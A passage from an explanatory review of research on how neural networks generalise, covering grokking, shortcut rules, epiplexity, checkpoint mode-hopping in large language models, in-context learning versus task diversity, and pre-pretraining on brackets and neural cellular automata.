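where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x and 1,024 on x^10. The polynomial settles on a straight line when the data lie on one, and uses higher powers when the data curve. It can also fit pure noise, just as the image classifier could fit random labels. In a further comparison, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order one, whatever the amount of data.

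Engineers often build a preference into a model as a hard limit. A convolutional network, for example, must by design process every part of an image in the same way. Wilson cites a finding that transformers, which have no such limit, can after training handle shifted images even more consistently than convolutional networks do. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes a similar case about language, citing a 2024 experiment in which models learned English more easily than any of the impossible variants researchers tried.

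Wilson wrote the polynomial's penalty himself, but nobody explicitly writes such a preference into a large network. His argument therefore shows that a soft preference would be enough, and leaves open how much of a network's preference comes from the weight space, the design or the training method. He doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Grokking*, described small networks that memorised first and generalised much later. They trained a transformer on half of all the divisions modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the withheld problems for 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

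That run was an extreme case. The researchers had turned off *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, to show how late generalisation could come. With more of the table in the training set, accuracy on training and withheld problems rose more closely together, and with less, the delay grew fast. On a related task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data added 40% to 50% to the time it needed to generalise. Removing five points would make that time five to eight times as long. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks failed to generalise within the allotted training even with 95% of the table. Although the table followed a rule, these networks only memorised their training problems, as the image classifier had memorised data with no rule.

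Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the additions modulo 113 and worked out what it computes. It memorised those additions quickly but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right.

The network's method treats numbers as positions on a circle. It represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrap-round takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. To add the angles, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

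cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

It then scores every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. The network therefore added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, and if all five frequencies count equally, its total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues found that removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

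Because the researchers knew the frequencies, they could follow the method as it developed. The network first memorised the training pairs. The trigonometric method then grew gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. That accuracy jumped only at the end, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers had acted as noise that spoiled the general method's output. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes a competition within the network between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. Weight decay favours whichever circuits get the training answers right with smaller weights.

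Weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking, since Power and colleagues' most famous run didn't use it. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation. One difference is that Nanda and colleagues computed each training step from the whole training set, while Power and colleagues used small batches, whose randomness may have acted as a mild regulariser.

The long delay before generalisation, known as grokking, also depends on the set-up. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The paper attributes the delay to the size of the weights. Training loss is low for any weights above a certain size, but test loss is low only in a middle range, so a network with large weights can fit its training data long before it generalises. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui,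 2023) found the same delay in linear regression, which does not use a neural network.

Researchers have since found methods similar to the trigonometric one in other networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a transformer that multiplies by converting the problem to addition, as logarithms do. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that adds numbers shown as pictures. But the task doesn't completely determine the method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same additions.

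### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

A bias towards short descriptions can also favour the wrong rule. A classifier might have to tell cows from camels in 1,000 photographs, all but 20 of which show cows on grass or camels on sand. A rule about the colour of the ground might take 50 bits, plus the bits needed to list each exception by its number in the collection, which is about 10 for 1,000 photographs and 16.6 for 100,000. If a rule about the animals' shapes takes 2,000 bits and has no exceptions, the ground rule is shorter for the 1,000 photographs, at about 250 bits including its exceptions.

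| | Ground colour plus exceptions | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs, 20 exceptions | 250 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 100,000 photographs, 2,000 exceptions | about 33,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 100,000 photographs, no exceptions | 50 bits | 2,000 bits |

In the first case, the shortest description combines a shortcut with some memorisation, and it would fail on a cow at the beach. With a hundred times more data and the same share of exceptions, the shape rule gives a much shorter description, because every exception to the shortcut has to be memorised. Without exceptions, no amount of data gives the shape rule this advantage.

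Wilson's bound does not protect against a ground-colour rule, because it covers only new cases from the same source as the training data, and the rule would still work on those.

### Epiplexity

Wilson's bound also takes the training data as given. He and others have since asked which data would leave a model with the most to reuse on other tasks. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure called *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from a dataset. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the one with the smallest value of

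|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is then the length of the best program,

S_T(X) = |P*|

and the second term for that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that remains unpredictable to this learner. Random digits have a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than guessing. A repeated pattern has little of either.

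The time limit matters because a learner may be unable to use the true rule even when it is short. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the result of repeatedly applying a simple update rule to a row of cells. A model that predicted the final state directly had to learn many approximate regularities. A model that worked through the intermediate states did worse than the direct model with little computing power, but suddenly did better above a threshold of computing power. Its epiplexity also dropped sharply, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule step by step.

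Since nobody can search through all programs, the researchers estimate epiplexity from a network's training. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss averages 6 bits per token over the first million tokens, 4.5 over the second million and 4 after that, the estimate is 2 million + 0.5 million = 2.5 million bits. A more rigorous method usually gives a figure several times smaller, though both methods rank datasets in mostly the same order.

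Finzi and colleagues used chess to test whether higher epiplexity goes with better performance out of distribution. They trained some models on games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. Putting the position first makes the games harder to predict, because the model has to work out which moves could have led to it. This order produced higher loss and higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the models trained with the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead.

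Finzi and colleagues also compared three kinds of data, using the same number of tokens and the same computing budget for each. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. The ranking fits the common experience that pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images, but three datasets are weak evidence that epiplexity explains the difference.

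If the link holds, developers could use epiplexity to choose synthetic data. But epiplexity measures how much structure a dataset contains, regardless of what that structure concerns, so a dataset full of elaborate shortcuts could also score well. Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee better results on a given task.

### Language models that switch between copying and computing

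In the arithmetic experiments, the general method eventually displaced the memorised answers. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome was much less settled in large language models. They tested *checkpoints* (copies of a model's weights saved during pretraining) from two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. Most of their tests set a tempting answer against the correct one.

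| Examples in the prompt | Test | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Equations whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Reviews with the labels swapped | a favourable review | positive | negative |
| Obvious truths and falsehoods | a day on Mercury is longer than its year | false | true |
| None | a bat and ball cost $1.10, the bat $1 more than the ball; the ball's price | $0.10 | $0.05 |

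A sixth test gave the model about 90 to 100 minor facts about a historical figure, such as the name of his dog, and then asked who he was and who his doctor was.

On the first test in the table, OLMo3 32B, which has 32 billion weights, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery took about 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the training up to that point. Wen and colleagues call this *mode-hopping*, and they found it in all six tests and in both families. From two trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3 32B identified Hitler from the minor facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The 7-billion-weight version switched less often because on several tasks it gave the tempting answer throughout.

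The researchers tried to rule out less interesting explanations for the swings. The same checkpoints performed steadily on ten ordinary datasets, so the models were not getting better and worse at everything. In all but the historical-figure test, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two fixed answers, so trouble with the answer format can't explain the swings. All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues had offered as the explanation for sudden abilities, can't explain them either, because the swings also appeared in the difference between the two probabilities. The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as is considered optimal for their size, in random order, so neither too little training nor a change in the type of text is a likely cause.

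The researchers also ran two checks for ordinary training noise. One extra training step hardly changed the results, even with a large step size, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The first check is limited evidence, because neighbouring checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, which is a great many steps. The researchers varied the examples in the prompts but had only one training run of each model, so they can't say whether a second run would switch at the same points.

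Wen and colleagues' explanation is that general circuits compete for a network's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which circuits dominate. This resembles the competition in grokking, except that neither kind of circuit dominates permanently. They didn't look for these circuits inside the models, but they did test the effect of the text. They continued training an OLMo3 32B checkpoint on text that had favoured either copying or computing in the original run. Each selection kept the model to the intended behaviour on the sums test, while randomly chosen text left it switching between the two. This is good evidence that the choice of text matters, at least on the one test they used to select it.

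The results don't support the idea that the whole model switches at once, as the word "mode" suggests. With swapped labels, a checkpoint's scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on judging sentiment and judging topic were almost unrelated. Scores on paraphrases of the same reviews did move together. The researchers suspect that the strength of the shallow cues matters, since the models followed them more often in longer reviews, which contain more words like "happy" and "sad".

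The swings can still affect later training. Wen and colleagues compared a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well across their tests, with one at 4.9 trillion, which did badly. After both were fine-tuned on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The later one scored 29.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint also resisted 53% of attempts to get a harmful answer by writing the answer's opening words for the model, compared with 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the final pretrained model, so the last checkpoint isn't always the best starting point.

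Wen and colleagues also used their checkpoints to test whether simpler solutions generalise better. They measured complexity in several ways, such as the number of independent dimensions in a layer's activity, and for each measure kept the layer where it correlated best with generalisation. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but a random measure gave 0.4 when its best layer was chosen the same way. Some measures correlated positively with generalisation at one layer and negatively at another, and checkpoints that generalised well could be either simple or complex.

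In a May 2026 blog post, Wen and colleagues said these results falsified the belief that simpler solutions generalise better. In their September paper, they say only that the picture is "more nuanced", which fits their tests better. They used rough stand-ins for description length, so the results are stronger evidence against relying on those measures than against simplicity bias itself. Simplicity also wouldn't always favour the correct answer in these tests, since counting 1, 2, 3, 4 is a simpler rule than doing the sums.

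## How many training tasks a model needs before it can learn new ones, 2022 to 2026

Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a network to learn in context, from examples in its input, trained it specifically to do so. They showed the network short series of labelled pictures and reshuffled the labels for each series, so it couldn't memorise the labels and had to learn them from the examples. GPT-3 learned in context without such training. Since 2022, researchers have trained small transformers on artificial data to find out what makes in-context learning appear and when it works on tasks not seen in training.

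### Why mixed sources reward learning from context

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that the ability to learn from context follows from the next-token prediction loss. Training text comes from many sources, and at the start of a passage a model has too little information to identify the source. Any context that narrows down the source improves the model's later predictions.

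In a simple example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Each training sequence records the flips of one coin, drawn at random. Before the first flip, the best estimate of the chance of heads is 50%. After one head, the sequence has an 80% chance of coming from the first coin, so the best estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After two heads it is 76%. A model with the lowest possible loss has to make these predictions, so it learns about the coin as it reads. If the bag held only one coin, the model would have nothing to learn from the earlier flips in its context.

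The general argument splits the loss by position. Let h(n) be the lowest average loss that any model could reach on token n after seeing all the tokens before it. If the statistics of the data don't depend on position, then

h(n + 1) ≤ h(n)

because an extra token of context can't make the best prediction worse. A model that minimises the total loss must match h(n) at every position, whatever its design. When Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from known sources, the loss at each position approached the calculated value. With a very large number of different coins, the avoidable part of the loss after n flips is about 1/(2n) nats, so it halves each time the number of flips doubles.

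In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and colleagues (2022) had proposed a similar account, in which a model infers the concept that the examples in a prompt share.

Riechers and colleagues limit their claim to sources that were in the training mix. If the two-coin model were tested on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the perfect predictor for that bag would conclude that it was seeing the 80% coin and keep predicting an 80% chance of heads, however many flips it saw. A model that minimises the training loss is therefore guaranteed to learn about sources from the training mix, but it can be certain to fail on a new one.

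### Bursts and rare items

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked which features of language encourage a model to use its context when it could memorise instead. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight labelled drawings, then a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. But in "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy the label from there.

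The researchers tested in-context learning with characters the model had never seen, randomly assigning them the labels 0 and 1. They tested memory with familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence. In-context learning improved as they made more of the training sequences bursty, and as they raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. It also improved when a character's label varied between sequences or its drawings varied more. Memory got worse in most of these cases. The changes made memorising harder, so copying from the context became the easier way to reduce the loss.

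Most of the models were good at only one of copying and remembering. They could do both when some characters were much more common than others. Specifically, a character's frequency had to be roughly proportional to 1/rank, as word frequencies are in many languages. Models trained on such data memorised the common characters and used the context for rare ones. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduced the main effects of the data in a minimal network built only from attention, the part of a transformer that lets one position read from others.

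Chan and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not learn in context from the same data. But recurrent networks did learn in context on the artificial text of Xie and colleagues, and in an experiment by Riechers and colleagues that required repeating a name from earlier in the passage. The failure may therefore have more to do with matching drawings to labels than with in-context learning in general.

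In-context learning can also disappear with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with only bursty sequences and trained up to a hundred times longer. The ability appeared, peaked and then faded while the training loss continued to fall. This is the reverse of grokking, where a general method displaces memorised answers. Using more characters slowed the fading, and moderate weight decay prevented it for as long as the researchers trained. Weight decay helped when applied to the layers thought to store memorised facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This suggests that copying fades because memorised labels compete with it. Singh and colleagues suspect that memorisation replaces copying because attention never picks out the matching drawing perfectly, so memorised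 labels can reach a slightly lower loss.

Later experiments differ on how completely in-context learning fades. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), it weakened after a few million steps on Omniglot but never vanished, and on simpler artificial data it might not fade at all. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the network still used the context to narrow its choices to the labels that appeared in the sequence, but relied on memory to choose the one that belonged to the drawing.

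### Regression with a limited number of tasks

The Omniglot tests show whether a model uses its context, but they don't give the best possible answer on a new task for comparison. Linear regression does. In the set-up of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, a transformer reads pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear function and predicts the next output. In the version used by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, a task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example has eight random inputs, x, and the output

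y = w · x + noise

where w · x means multiplying each input by its number in w and adding up the results. The noise has variance σ² = 0.25, and the model sees up to 16 examples of one task.

Earlier experiments drew a new task w for every training sequence. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks once and trained the model only on those, with fresh inputs and noise for each sequence. They then tested the model on new tasks drawn the same way. The model could solve the training problem in two ways.

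*Task averaging* compares the examples with each memorised task and takes an average weighted by fit:

ŵ = Σ p(i) · w(i), with p(i) ∝ exp(−Σ (y − w(i) · x)² / 2σ²)

The sum inside the exponential runs over the examples in the prompt, and the weights p(i) add up to 1. This method gives the lowest possible training loss and is the same one the ideal predictor uses for the bag of coins.

*Ridge regression* ignores the memorised tasks and fits the examples directly:

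ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, one example per row, y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Ridge regression gives the lowest average loss over all possible tasks, because the researchers drew w from a normal distribution centred on zero.

With a single input, w is a slope, and the ridge formula becomes Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). Suppose the training tasks had only two slopes, 2 and −1. The prompt gives the outputs for x = 1 and x = 2, which happen to have no noise, and the model must predict the output at x = 3.

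| Task in the prompt | Examples (x, y) | Correct answer | Task averaging | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 2, from training | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Slope 1, new | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6.00 | 2.86 |

On the new task, the squared errors add up to 5 for the slope of 2 and 20 for the slope of −1. The weights are proportional to e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻⁴⁰, so task averaging puts almost all its weight on the slope of 2, which is wrong but closer to the true slope. Ridge regression is slightly worse than task averaging on the familiar task but far better on the new one.

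With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's performance closely matched task averaging, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To find where the model switches, the researchers gave it more training sequences without adding tasks. This extra training brought its predictions closer to task averaging if the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), and closer to ridge regression if it was above. Above the threshold, the model also solved new tasks about as well as any method could.

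In the standard run of 128 million sequences, a model with 2¹⁵ training tasks saw each one about 3,900 times. It still didn't specialise in them, even though doing so would have reduced its training loss. The account of in-context learning as inference over the training tasks therefore fits models trained on fewer tasks than the threshold, but not those trained on more. The result also goes beyond Riechers and colleagues' argument, because these models could handle new tasks only by not reaching the lowest possible training loss.

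Raventós and colleagues tested two less interesting explanations. The models might not have trained for long enough to memorise so many tasks, but training a smaller network four times longer didn't move its threshold, which stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. The transformer might also have been averaging over blurred memories of its training tasks, which would cover some of the space between them, but it still did better on new tasks than task averaging with the most helpful amount of blur.

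The threshold number of training tasks roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, first from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This is surprisingly slow growth, because the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Deeper or wider networks had higher thresholds, at least among small networks, probably because they had more room to memorise.

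Models above the threshold may not stay general forever. Below it, the smaller networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, much as in-context learning faded on Omniglot. The turning point came about 39% later for each doubling of M. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) attributes such reversals to a solution that fits the training tasks better but takes longer to learn.

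*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) extends this idea to artificial documents written from a mixture of topics. In its theory, a model that has specialised in those topics has an avoidable loss of about P/(2n), where P is the number of parameters that describe the topics and n is the number of training tokens. Twice as many topics thus require about twice as much text. Above a certain diversity, the model learns the in-context solution first and keeps it longer the more topics there are, but it eventually specialises. If regression works the same way, the threshold of Raventós and colleagues partly depends on how long they trained their models. The smaller networks that had more tasks than the threshold kept moving towards ridge regression until the end of even the longest runs, which is some evidence against this, though still longer training might have reversed the trend.

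### How widely the tasks are spread

Thousands of tasks may still be very similar, so Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the spread of the tasks as well as their number. They used regression with ten inputs and fixed the length of the weight vector w, so that tasks differed only in direction, like points on a globe. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole. A cap of 90° covers one hemisphere, and a cap of 180° covers the whole globe. They then tested each model on tasks at different distances from that pole.

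Models trained on tasks from a small cap did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly on those outside it. Once the cap reached about 120°, models did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noisy outputs, this change happened at about 135°. An ideal predictor for the training tasks could not have done this, because it would choose only directions inside the cap.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of all directions, so only about 6% were new. But the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120° cap contains 75% of directions, so the share of directions in training can't be the whole explanation. Even models trained on a 45° cap, which contains less than 1% of directions in ten dimensions, had some success outside it.

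Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models with caps from 15° to 180° and between 4 and 2,048 tasks, and combined the results in a phase diagram with three regions:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks at the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | poor | poor |
| Many, from a narrow cap | good | poor |
| Many, from a wide cap | good | good |

The number of training tasks a model needed to succeed at the opposite pole depended on how widely those tasks were spread. When a few training tasks were spread over a wide cap, the model failed even on new tasks inside the cap, probably because the training tasks were too far apart.

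Narrow training also helped when the prompt contained only a few examples. Models trained on small caps then beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, on tasks from their own cap, because their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers.

The researchers found similar transitions in a classification task and when the hidden function was a small neural network, though in one version of the neural network task the change came at 60°. They also describe other work in which transformers failed after different changes, such as unfamiliar inputs or a new kind of relation between inputs and outputs, like a curve when the model had been trained on straight lines.

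*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) explains mathematically how a model can succeed on tasks that had no chance of appearing in training. It assumes that tasks lie in a few low-dimensional subspaces. Under this assumption, the model first learns the structure that the tasks share and then learns their differences much faster.

### The match between training and test tasks

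Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, allow tasks to vary more in some directions than in others. They derive an exact formula for the error of a simplified attention layer when its size and its training data are both very large. One part of the error depends on how well the test tasks match the training tasks:

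mismatch error = (1/d) Σ v(i) · k(i)

The sum runs over the d directions in which tasks can vary. The term v(i) is how much the test tasks vary in direction i, and k(i) measures how poorly pretraining prepared the model for that direction. k(i) is smaller when the training tasks varied more in that direction, and it also depends on the number of training tasks, the number of examples in each prompt and the noise.

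Suppose tasks vary in two directions, and k is 0.1 for the direction that was common in training and 0.9 for the rare one. If test tasks vary equally in both directions (v = 1 for each), the mismatch error is 0.5. The error falls to 0.1 if all the variation is in the common direction (v = 2 and 0) and rises to 0.9 if it is all in the rare one. A model can therefore do better on a narrow test than on tasks drawn from the same distribution as its training tasks.

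The formula also shows that adding training tasks can increase the error when test tasks vary mainly in directions that were rare in training. A likely reason is that with more tasks, the model learns more precisely which directions are common in training. Raventós and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect, because their tasks varied equally in all directions.

When the model had few training tasks, concentrating them in the most important directions sometimes gave a lower error than matching the test distribution exactly, because the model learned those directions well instead of learning every direction poorly.

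Letey and colleagues tested the mismatch measure on a two-layer transformer with standard nonlinear components. The measure's rank correlation with test error was 0.99. A much simpler measure, which only compares how much training and test tasks vary in each direction, reached 0.96. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the match between training and test tasks matters, but weaker evidence that predicting performance requires the full formula. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes sharp predictions of this kind only for a simplified single-layer model.

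### From regression to language

A regression task is a list of numbers, so researchers can count tasks and measure the distance between them. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, so there is no task count to compare with 2¹⁵. The threshold also differed about eightfold between the two network sizes they tested, so the number can't be applied directly to language models.

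Model size may have opposite effects in regression and language. Larger networks needed to train on more regression tasks before they stopped relying on memorised ones, whereas language models showed noticeable in-context learning only as they grew larger. Both could be true if text contains so many tasks that even the largest models can't memorise them all, but no one has shown this.

Fading has some support from full-sized models. Singh and colleagues didn't test any, and suggested that the many rare words in language would delay the effect. In their test, the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3 and Apertus a similar test, using film reviews with swapped labels, and the models' ability to follow the prompt came and went during pretraining. This fits a competition between context and memory, but one in which memory's advantage isn't permanent.

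Recent work on language also suggests that the number of tasks is only part of the explanation. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) measures diversity by the linguistic categories in the training data and finds that this diversity helps models handle new combinations. In one case, however, similarity between two constructions seemed to matter more. This agrees with Letey and colleagues' emphasis on the match between training and test.

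Adding tasks to a training mix makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the test, and leaves less training for each task if the total stays the same. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) controls for both. Its models train on between 1 and 16 kinds of integer arithmetic, and the tasks kept out of training include finding the number before a given number. Some control models train without the most similar tasks, such as finding the number after a given number. Another trains on all 16 tasks for twice as long, so that it gets as much training on each one as a model with eight tasks.

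## Learning from data without language, 2020 to 2026

When a model trained on text does well at a new task, it may have read something similar. To rule this out, researchers have trained models on data with no words in it, such as rows of brackets or changing patterns of cells, and only then on text. They call this first stage *pre-pretraining*. It is usually short, often about 2% as long as the text training. Researchers then compare the model with the same network trained on text alone. If the first stage helps, the reason can't be that its data contained the answers.

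Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained networks on music and computer code in 2020 to prepare them for human language. In 2021 Lu and colleagues reused a language model, with most of its weights frozen, on images and proteins. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained models on cellular automata of varying complexity (grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule). Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* that this training sped up learning on abstract reasoning tasks and slightly improved predictions of chess moves.

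### Brackets

A closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one, much as a verb has to agree with a subject several words back. In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky generated nested brackets with a simple program. At each step, it had a 49% chance of opening a new bracket and a 51% chance of closing the most recent open one. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open.

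Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four artificial languages. They trained models with 160 million weights on one of the languages and then on about 665 million tokens of web text.

| Artificial language | Example | Later loss on text |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket, nested | ((())) | lower |
| Several kinds, nested | ([{}]) | lower |
| Several kinds, allowed to cross | ([{])} | lowest |
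| A sequence and its copy | 123123 | no improvement |

A program can check crossing brackets by keeping a separate count for each kind, but to check nested brackets of several kinds, it also has to remember the order in which they opened. Hu and colleagues argue that the best preparation combines nested dependencies like those in language with a rule that transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer sequences.

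The crossing brackets worked best after only 500 training steps, or about 30 million tokens, and further bracket training raised the later loss on text. Training on random strings first was worse than no first stage, so extra training steps alone don't explain the benefit. Imitation brackets that had the right frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but ignored the matching rule were less useful than real brackets, though they improved as their statistics got closer to the real ones.

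A billion-weight model trained first on brackets needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary model of the same size reached after 1.63 billion tokens. Their final losses differed by only about 0.6%, according to Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. Loss falls slowly late in training, so even a small reduction can take many more tokens.

Hu and colleagues then checked whether the model still used what it had learned from brackets. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of its attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) that mattered most for brackets. They trained the whole model on text and switched off the other half of the heads. The model did better than when they kept a random half, though not as well as with all its heads, so the heads that had learned brackets were still important for text.

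### Neural cellular automata

In a *neural* cellular automaton, a small neural network supplies the rule by which cells change. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated each training sequence in six steps:

1. Fill a 12 × 12 grid at random, with each cell in one of ten states. The edges wrap round.
2. Give a small network random weights and leave them fixed.
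3. For every cell, feed the network the states of that cell and its eight neighbours. The output determines the cell's next state.
4. Update all the cells together, then repeat to produce a series of grids.
5. Cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2 × 2 cells and write each block as one token. Four cells with ten states each allow 10,000 different tokens.
6. Compress the sequence with the program gzip, and discard it if it shrinks to half its size or less.

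The next sequence gets a new random network and therefore a new rule.

Gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. A grid that stops changing after a few updates compresses to almost nothing, and a model trained to predict it would learn little more than copying. Gzip can't distinguish a complicated rule from noise, as epiplexity is meant to do, but this matters less here because every sequence follows a rule, apart from a little randomness.

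A transformer then learns to predict the next token without access to the small network that produced the sequence. The first grid is random and can't be predicted, but each later grid shows 144 cells changing under the same rule. By comparing these cells with their earlier neighbourhoods, the transformer can start to work out the rule and predict the next grid. It has to do this from a small fraction of the possible cases, because there are a billion possible neighbourhoods and a sequence of 1,024 tokens shows fewer than 4,000 updates. Memorising rules doesn't help much, because the 164 million tokens used in the main experiments made up about 160,000 sequences, each with its own rule. Learning from context helped with the bag of coins for a similar reason, but the bag held only two coins.

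Lee and colleagues measured the effect on text by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. These are the results for models with 1.6 billion weights, which trained on 164 million tokens of each kind of data before the main training:

| First stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
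|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| General web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Educational web text | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

On web text, the automata lowered perplexity by 5.7%, or 0.06 nats per token. A model with 3 billion weights, trained on 98 billion tokens of educational text, improved by about 6% and reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. The largest gain, 8.6%, came from a model with only 400 million weights.

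Training first on automata gave 5% lower perplexity and 1.4 times faster learning even when compared with a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of text, almost ten times as much data. Lee and colleagues suggest that models first learn shallow, local patterns from text, whereas each automaton sequence requires them to infer a rule. But the text model was handicapped because its training was split into two stages, between which the researchers restarted the learning-rate schedule and cleared the optimiser's record of recent gradients. Stern and colleagues found that clearing this record worsened the final loss of their own model, which was trained on text throughout.

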